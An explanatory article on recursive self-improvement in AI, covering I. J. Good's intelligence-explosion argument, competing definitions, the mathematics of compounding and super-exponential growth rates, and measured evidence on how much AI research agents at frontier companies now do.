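# Recursive self-improvement and the argument that AI progress could compound daily

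## The idea of AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. In the strict sense, the loop involves no human work. Some people argue that such a loop could increase the rate of improvement itself, in one illustration from 1% a day to 100% and then 1000% a day. Others expect a moderate speed-up or a brief burst of faster progress. For most of its history the argument was about hypothetical machines, but it now concerns a few companies that routinely use their AI models to write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them.

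### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing and who proposed it several times within a few years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might get there. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any earlier progress in any science, which is a much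 weaker claim than growth without limit.

The usual source for this idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good adds that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage.

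With its tacit steps written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Designing AI is intellectual work.
2. AI can come to do that work.
3. Better AI does the work better.
4. Nothing else holds the loop back.

Good states that design is intellectual work, and he defines the machine as able to do it. He leaves the rest of the argument implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this includes even the repetition, in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

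Even if better AI is better at improving AI, an explosion in capability does not necessarily follow. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 50%, the next by 25%, the next by 12.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches 2.4 times the starting level. An explosion requires each machine to be enough better at design to make up for whatever makes the next gain harder to find.

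Good himself saw other possible obstacles. In his 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence may have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it has none. In a note, he considered whether a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

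Feedback loops of this kind are common and mostly harmless. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work it could do. A chip-design tool helps with part of an engineer's job, whereas AI systems could take over a growing share of AI research, so that each advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next.

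### What counts as self-improvement

The phrase "AI that improves AI" covers several things with very different consequences. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that people use "self-improving" both for a model that rereads a draft and corrects a mistake and for an agent that rewrites its own codebase. The simplest case is a system that gets better at its tasks. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the results. Its basic design did not change, and it did not get better at designing programs that learn chess.

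A system that gets better at improving itself is a different matter. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is what is being improved at version k, for instance a model's internal parameters or the software around it. Φ is the feedback on how well X performs. I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and tests changes, then selects and applies the good ones. In AlphaZero, X changed from round to round while I stayed the same. Recursion in the full sense begins when the improver also changes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015 between weak RSI, which tunes a system within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, and strong RSI, which increases the system's ability to improve. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed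 system had convincingly achieved strong RSI by July 2026.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where an AI helps to build the next version of itself, and that version then needs less effort to find another improvement of similar size. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system needs 1,000 machine-hours to find a change that makes training 10% cheaper. The gain is recursive if its successor finds the next 10% in 800 machine-hours, but not if the successor needs 1,200, even if it is much better at everything else. Sunehag reserves the term RSI for cases where such gains continue along a chain of successors.

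Recursive self-improvement can also mean that a research organisation's AI speeds up work on its next model, without any system having to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea this way, as feedback in the development of a technology, with people, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres all taking part. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the "self" in the phrase refers to anything able to keep going alone. Each automated step depends on some signal that stands in for human judgement. Programming supplies good signals because code either passes its tests or fails them, but progress on such tasks does not imply that AI is advancing in the other abilities the feedback loop would use.

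An organisation can also speed up without any recursive gain in Sunehag's sense. If the successor above needs 1,200 machine-hours, but the company has doubled its machines, the next improvement arrives after 600 hours instead of 1,000. Progress has accelerated even though each step takes more machine-hours. A faster pace of releases is therefore weak evidence that AI has become better at improving AI, since the company may only be spending more. But the organisation is still the right thing to watch when asking how fast AI could advance, because organisations produce frontier models.

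Definitions of RSI vary. Ord uses the term very loosely, for everything from a lab where humans still do almost all the work to one where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or die away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, also reserves RSI for full automation, and calls the partial kind "AI R&D automation". Much of the apparent disagreement about whether RSI has begun comes from these different definitions, since it has begun in the loose sense but not in the strict one.

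### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Work on one starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure, a new training method, or a different mix of data. Engineers turn the ideas into code. Researchers then test them, mostly on models far smaller than the one they intend to build, because testing every idea at full size would cost too much. Meanwhile, others gather and clean the training data, and increasingly use existing models to generate it.

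The large training run comes next. It teaches the model to predict how text continues by adjusting the model's parameters over and over on many thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can last three months or more. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Finally, the company evaluates the model's abilities and safety, and uses the results to help choose what to try in the next round.

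Anthropic divides the human work of developing AI into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI that writes excellent code may still depend on people to tell it what the code should do.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* lists computing power, data, algorithms and talent as the inputs to a model. Algorithms are a product of earlier research, so the loop is easier to follow with algorithms left out of the inputs and computing power split by use.

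| Input | What it does | How better AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Produces ideas and code, runs and interprets experiments | AI agents take over tasks from people |
| Experiment compute | Tests ideas before the final run | Better choice of experiments; cheaper tests |
| Training compute | Runs the final, large training | More efficient algorithms get more from the same chips |
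| Data | Gives the model something to learn from | Models generate and grade training material |

AI could change research labour more abruptly than any other input to AI progress. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, the chips available to a single company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Unlike human researchers, however, these systems would take up chips that the company also wants for experiments and training.

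Better AI could also help design and manufacture more chips, but new factories and data centres take years to build. Software improvements can feed back into the research almost at once. Much recent work, including Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, an accelerating loop driven only by better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed.

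### Effective compute

Researchers compare progress in software with progress in hardware using a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computation. A year later it can afford 400 units, and its researchers have found algorithms that reach the same performance with a third of the computation. The new training run is equivalent to 400 × 3 = 1,200 of the old units, so effective compute has grown twelvefold while computation has grown fourfold. Without any new chips, the better algorithms would have given the company the equivalent of 300 units.

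*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes the same calculation for the industry. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year. It also cites a newer estimate of sixfold for algorithms, which would make the product 22.5. The range is wide because an error in any factor carries into the product. Holding the stock of chips fixed removes the first two factors and leaves only algorithmic efficiency, growing three to six times a year, and a software intelligence explosion would have to start from that rate and raise it.

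Effective compute measures what goes into a model, but the resulting ability is harder to quantify. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute a year raises ability by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. They leave open which is closer to the truth, so a percentage rate of "AI improvement" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which quantity is growing.

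### From Good to the companies' plans

For decades after Good, only a small number of theorists pursued the idea. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, worked out how the loop could in principle produce infinite growth in a finite time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, coined the term "recursive self-improvement", which Ord traces to a 2001 text. Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a first system just capable enough to start improving itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The proofs protect it from bad changes, but they require complete knowledge of the program, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove.

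The companies seem to have built something more like the research organisation than the seed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) recorded that by January 2026 leading developers had begun using their own systems to speed up research, with each generation contributing to the next. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* called agents that build their own next versions an explicit milestone for every frontier lab, and singled out OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns". In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated research intern and aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, though humans still directed the experiments.

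Some of the people doing this work are uneasy about it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote Chan and colleagues' warning. Salvaggio notes that talk of an intelligence explosion coincided with Anthropic's stock-market launch. The companies' plans are good evidence of where they will put their money and chips, but much weaker evidence that the loop will accelerate.

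That depends on Good's premises. Hardly anyone now disputes that designing AI is intellectual work. The premise that AI can come to do this work has to be judged by looking at particular research tasks and at how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Whether better AI does the work better by a large enough margin depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The premise that nothing else limits the loop includes several claims, such as that experiments will not run short of computing power and that a round of the loop need not take months. Measured speed-ups test the premises together. If a company's AI does far more of the research but its models improve no faster than before, at least one premise is false.

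## What 1%, 100% and 1000% a day would mean

Suppose that AI improves by 1% a day. The better AI does research faster, so after a while it improves by 100% a day, and later by 1000% a day. These figures summarize a theory that the futurist Ramez Naam describes and disputes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). As he describes it, capabilities surge to superintelligence in a year, months or even days.

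### Constant rates

An improvement of 1% a day compounds, because each day's 1% also applies to all the earlier gains. The level doubles in 70 days and after a year is about 38 times its starting value (1.01³⁶⁵). At 100% a day, the level doubles daily. At 1000% a day, it grows elevenfold daily, because each day's gain is ten times the current level.

| Constant rate | Time to double | Growth in 30 days | Growth in a year |
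|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a day | 70 days | 1.35-fold | 38-fold |
| 100% a day | 1 day | 1.1 billion-fold | about 10¹¹⁰-fold |
| 1000% a day | 7 hours | about 10³¹-fold | about 10³⁸⁰-fold |

A stock of memory chips that began with one chip and doubled every day would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe in nine months. Efficiency or ability might not need so much matter to grow, but it is still hard to say what a year of growth at 100% or 1000% a day would mean. These rates make sense only as descriptions of a short burst. A week of daily doubling multiplies the starting level by 128, and a week at 1000% a day multiplies it by 19 million, so anyone who predicts such rates also needs to say how long they would last.

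For AI progress to go from 1% a day to 100% a day, the first two figures in the illustration, the growth rate itself has to rise. Compounding at a constant 1% only makes the daily gains larger in absolute terms. Around day 463, the system gains as much in one day as its entire starting level, or 100% of the day-zero level. But its level by then is 100 times higher than at the start, so the day's gain is still 1% of the current level.

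### A growth rate that rises

In the illustration, the rate rises because better AI does research faster. The usual way to write this down is

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is the level of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how strongly a higher level feeds back into the speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kAᵖ⁻¹. If p is 1, the level drops out and the growth rate stays constant. If p is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles. If p is 0.8, each doubling of the level cuts the growth rate by 13%.

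To find out when the rate reaches a given figure, differentiate g:

dg/dt = (p − 1)kAᵖ⁻² × dA/dt = (p − 1)g²

The last step uses the fact that dA/dt equals gA. It follows that 1/g falls by the same amount, p − 1, every day. Starting from a rate g₀, the growth rate on day t is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (p − 1)g₀t)

With g₀ at 1% a day and p at 2, 1/g starts at 100 and falls by one each day. The rate takes 50 days to double to 2%, then reaches 10% on day 90, 100% on day 99 and 1000% less than 22 hours later, on day 99.9. On day 100 the formula divides by zero, and the level is infinite.

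These are instantaneous rates, like the reading on a speedometer. A car showing 100 km/h has not necessarily covered 100 km in the past hour. With p at 2, however, the instantaneous daily rate equals the actual growth over the previous 24 hours. The level on day 99 is exactly double the level on day 98, and the level on day 99.9 is exactly eleven times the level 24 hours earlier.

Other values of p give very different histories from the same 1% start.

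| p | What happens to the growth rate | Reaches 100% a day | Level by then | Reaches 1000% a day | Level by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Halves in 500 days | Never | – | Never | – |
| 1 | Stays at 1% | Never | – | Never | – |
| 1.2 | Rises | Day 495 | 10¹⁰ times the start | Day 499.5 | 10¹⁵ times |
| 1.5 | Rises | Day 198 | 10,000 times | Day 199.8 | 1 million times |
| 2 | Rises | Day 99 | 100 times | Day 99.9 | 1,000 times |

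With p at 0.8, AI keeps getting better without limit, but the feedback is too weak to keep the daily percentage gain from shrinking. After 500 days, AI is 32 times better than at the start and is improving by only 0.5% a day.

The levels in the table matter as much as the dates. If p is 2, AI has to become 100 times better before its growth rate is 100 times higher, but if p is 1.2, it has to become ten billion times better. So although any p above 1 mathematically leads to infinity, a value only slightly above 1 requires enormous room for improvement before growth speeds up dramatically. The illustration's jump from 1% to 100% therefore assumes either very strong feedback or a technology that can still improve enormously. Whether the real value of p is above or below 1 depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

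### Faster than exponential, without reaching infinity

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. In the equation above, growth is both whenever p is greater than 1, so the two are easy to confuse. *CS 2881r Week 6: Recursive Self-Improvement*, Qin, Khan and Liu's lecture notes for a Harvard course on AI safety, lists three forms of growth: adding a constant amount each period, multiplying by a constant each period, and multiplying by a constant in ever shorter periods until the curve becomes vertical. Ord shows that growth can also fall between the last two, where it is super-exponential but not singular.

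The difference is easiest to see in doubling times. With p at 2 and a start of 1% a day, the first doubling takes 50 days, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 days. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 50 days, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. The doubling time still shrinks toward zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit, so infinitely many doublings never fit into a finite time. The doubling time falls below one day after about 225 days, when the level has risen a quadrillionfold, and the level is still finite on every later date.

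Growth of roughly this kind follows from the equation dA/dt = kA log A. Ord suggests that it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn from one another's results. Growth is then faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of equations of this type give this result, since a small extra obstacle to research would make growth slower than exponential. The result becomes typical once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

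Ord also gives an example in monthly rates. Suppose some important measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the rate continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, the level grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, although a reader of the earlier economic models might conclude from the first three months that the level is heading for infinity. The rate reaches 100% in the tenth month, when the level is about 67 times its starting value, and 1000% only in the hundredth.

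The formula for g can be used to tell these cases apart. In the power equation, 1/g falls in a straight line. Rates of 10%, 20% and 30% have reciprocals of 10, 5 and 3.3, so the decline is already slowing. If the power equation had produced the step from 10% to 20%, the reciprocal would have fallen from 10 to 5 and then to zero, and the level would have become infinite one month later.

Growth that never becomes singular can still outpace singular growth for a long time. Suppose a growth rate starts at 1% a day and gains one percentage point every day. It reaches 100% on day 99, exactly when the p = 2 curve does. By then the level has risen by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, against only 100 for the singular curve, because the rate rose steadily while the singular curve's rate rose mostly in the last few days. The steadily rising rate doesn't reach 1000% a day until day 999, whereas the singular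 curve gets there less than a day after reaching 100%. Whether growth is mathematically singular is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive it would be. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and treats the date when the curve does so as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

### What a short record can reveal

These curves look alike at first. If growth starts at 1% a day, the level after 30 days has risen 34% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 1, and 36% when p is 1.2. The percentage growth rate keeps falling on the first path and the last path reaches infinity on day 500, but on day 30 they are less than 2% apart. On day 90, the three levels are still only 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 times their starting value. The p = 2 curve has by then reached ten times its starting value, so a 90-day record could at least reveal very strong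 feedback.

Measurements of AI are much less exact than this. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert would need, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. At face value, that is growth of about 1.2% a day. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so anything from 0.1% to 3.4% a day would fit, even if the older model's figure were exactly right.

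Part of the problem is that METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Even perfect measurements of past growth would not settle whether growth is singular because, as Ord points out, that depends on the entire curve, including the part nobody has observed. For example, a curve could follow p = 2 until AI was ten times better and p = 0.8 from then on, and the change could not be predicted from data on the first stretch. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also want to know how p has been changing.

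The published argument closest to the 1%, 100%, 1000% one has this problem. It appears in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra argues that AI will probably speed up researchers more and more as it gets better. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

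We can't tell from a single doubling of the pace how the rate will change next. It might stay at its new level, as it would if AI had given research a one-time boost. It might double once a year, taking 6.6 years to go from 1% a day to 100% and ten years to reach 1000%. Or each doubling might take half as long as the last, so that if the first took a year, all the rest would fit into the following year. Cotra's conclusion requires something close to this last pattern, so it needs other reasons to expect stronger feedback, such as evidence about which research tasks AI is taking over.

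### Today's pace on the same scale

The starting figure of 1% a day is not far from the present rate of progress. The daily rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor divided by 365, so a sixfold gain in a year is 1.79/365, or 0.49% a day.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 0.49% |
| Software efficiency, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 0.63% |
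| The same, 80% range | 2-fold to 50-fold | 0.19% to 1.07% |
| Effective compute (Genewein and colleagues) | 11-fold to 22-fold | 0.66% to 0.85% |
| Fall in the cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 0.70% |
| The illustration's starting point | 38-fold | 1% |

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The research group Epoch AI published the best guess of tenfold in its newsletter, where "software" covers better data as well as better algorithms. The cost figure comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which tracks the cheapest way of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), expresses the same trend as a fall of about 47% a quarter.

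Some individual series have already passed 1% a day. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 750-fold, or about 1.2% a day. But this is only one exam, and the average across the five benchmarks is much lower.

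Running costs and training efficiency are different quantities. Cheaper chips, for instance, lower the cost of answering a question but don't change algorithmic efficiency. Companies release new models weeks or months apart, and 0.49% a day, or about 16% a month, is an average over those jumps, so it doesn't imply that anything improves daily.

The efficiency estimates are especially uncertain. The simplest method is to pick a level of ability, find models that reach it with less and less training computation, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, and some of the resulting lines imply absurd gains of 30,000-fold a year. The error bars across the studies of basic training that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. More elaborate statistical models have weaknesses too, such as assuming that every company has equally good software at any given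 time. The newsletter's writer concedes that correcting this assumption in one of his earlier papers might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The guess of a tenfold gain each year also implies, surprisingly, that training DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as training GPT-2 almost six years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model whose basic design is not radically different from GPT-2's. The writer suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, along with a few inventions that help more as models get larger, but is not sure that even these account for a gain that large.

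Even a perfect estimate of today's rate would give us only the starting point, g₀, and not p. Companies achieved recent gains while hiring more researchers and buying many more chips, so a steady rate of progress could be consistent with strong feedback or with none at all. The current pace makes 1% a day believable, but it isn't evidence for 100% or 1000%.

### One per cent of what?

The same progress can look linear, exponential or explosive, depending on the scale.

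In chess, the same progress can be described as linear or exponential. Players and programs have ratings called Elo scores. As Ord explains, each player has an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The Elo score is the logarithm of that strength, with constants chosen to fit an older rating system. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its strength grows exponentially, by a third each year.

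A percentage of an Elo score is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the scale had started 1,000 points higher, every program's percentage gains would be smaller, but it would play no differently. A 1% gain in strength, however, is well defined and corresponds to 1.7 Elo points.

Taking logarithms has the same effect on other measures. If a level grows by 1% a day, its logarithm rises in a straight line. If the level's growth rate rises by one percentage point a day, its logarithm curves upwards, but the logarithm's percentage growth shrinks over time. Growth can therefore be super-exponential on one scale and not on another. Singular growth appears on both scales, because if a quantity reaches infinity on day 100, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that anyone looking for singular growth can use either.

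Ord adds that this fails when one measure has a maximum and the other does not, as with time horizons. For example, an AI agent might have a 10% chance of making a mistake it cannot recover from in each hour of work, and its developers might cut that chance by a tenth of a percentage point every day.

| Day | Chance of failure per hour | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
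| 0 | 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 90 | 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 99 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | Infinite |

The success rate rises by ten percentage points in a straight line, while the time horizon follows almost exactly the p = 2 curve from earlier and becomes infinite on day 100. The agent has only stopped making mistakes on one type of task. Real agents do not fail at such a constant rate, but Ord notes that METR's measure behaves somewhat like this one, and that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas, and a rival could still solve much harder problems.

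Time horizons also depend on which tasks are used to measure them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam infers them by converting scores on a general index into METR's units, and the conversion may explain some of the gap.

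A constant 33-fold gap would not change the growth rate. If horizons grew fourfold a year, real work would lag the benchmark by about two and a half years but follow the same path. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If so, "AI is improving by 1% a day" could be true of benchmark tasks but not of the research work that the feedback loop depends on. The evidence covers only four months at one company, though.

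Efficiency also varies with the size of the training run in which it is measured, even though it compares the computation needed for the same result. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, near the largest runs of recent years in the experimenters' data, gives more than 20,000 times. That is a very long extrapolation, but even the two measured values show that the same invention can bring different efficiency gains at different sizes. A company that only trains larger models may therefore appear to be making algorithmic progress, even though its researchers have discovered nothing new.

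Describing acceleration by how many years of ordinary progress AI makes in a given time avoids some of these problems. Ord imagines a loop that makes AI follow the path human researchers would have taken, but ten times as fast. This would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year on any scale, because changing the scale only relabels the points on the path.

If a tenfold rise in effective compute counts as one year of ordinary progress, roughly the rate that Genewein and colleagues give, then growth of 1% a day amounts to 1.6 years of progress per year. At 100% a day, a year of progress takes 3.3 days, and at 1000% a day it takes slightly less than one day. The claim is that AI research would go from somewhat faster than today to a year's worth of advances every day.

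The weak point of this approach is the baseline, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help once researchers use it for everything. METR instead compared Anthropic's latest year with the previous one, using points on an index of capabilities. Calling progress "twice as fast" in that comparison means assuming that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

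## How much of AI research AI can do

AI agents now do much of the practical work in AI research, such as writing code and monitoring experiments, while people still choose most of what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) breaks the work down in detail, using six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. It reports that code for research and infrastructure made up the largest part of the agents' output in January. By August the agents were producing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

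That share is only a rough guide to how much of the research AI does, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### From code to ideas

At the July 2025 workshop that led to the report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an employee of a frontier AI company described using AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. CSET notes that he could not have made nearly as many by himself.

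Agents also help run and fix experiments. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. AI can also now reliably reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, a task measured by the CORE-Bench benchmark. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't require choosing the research question.

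The evidence on original ideas is more mixed. In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the coding agent Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

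Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Day-to-day research consists largely of such choices, so the improvement matters. But people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, and picking the next step is a narrower skill than deciding which project deserves months of work.

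CSET arranges research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through experiments and ideas up to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. OpenAI has since introduced an internal "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the index covers debugging research systems, speeding up code for AI chips, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, so the score does not show what share of AI research the model can do. Most of the listed tasks also belong on the lower rungs.

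### How often agents succeed

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for August to mid-October of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users.

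OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A researcher who learns that agents are good at monitoring will give them more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents have not improved. The success rate can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks.

A success rate of 46% does not mean that AI does 46% of the work, because people have to describe the task, check the result and deal with failures. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, describing and checking it take half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. With AI, the task would then take the researcher about 2.1 hours on average, a saving of about 29%.

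| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

At 25%, delegation hardly saves any time. The real savings may be larger, since a failed attempt can contain useful code and the researcher can work on something else in the meantime. They may be smaller if checking takes longer than half an hour. Longer tasks have often needed human help. In the months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

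Researchers at OpenAI still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, instead measures the share of AI research and development work that Claude leads. It put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate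 Claude model rated each on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy.

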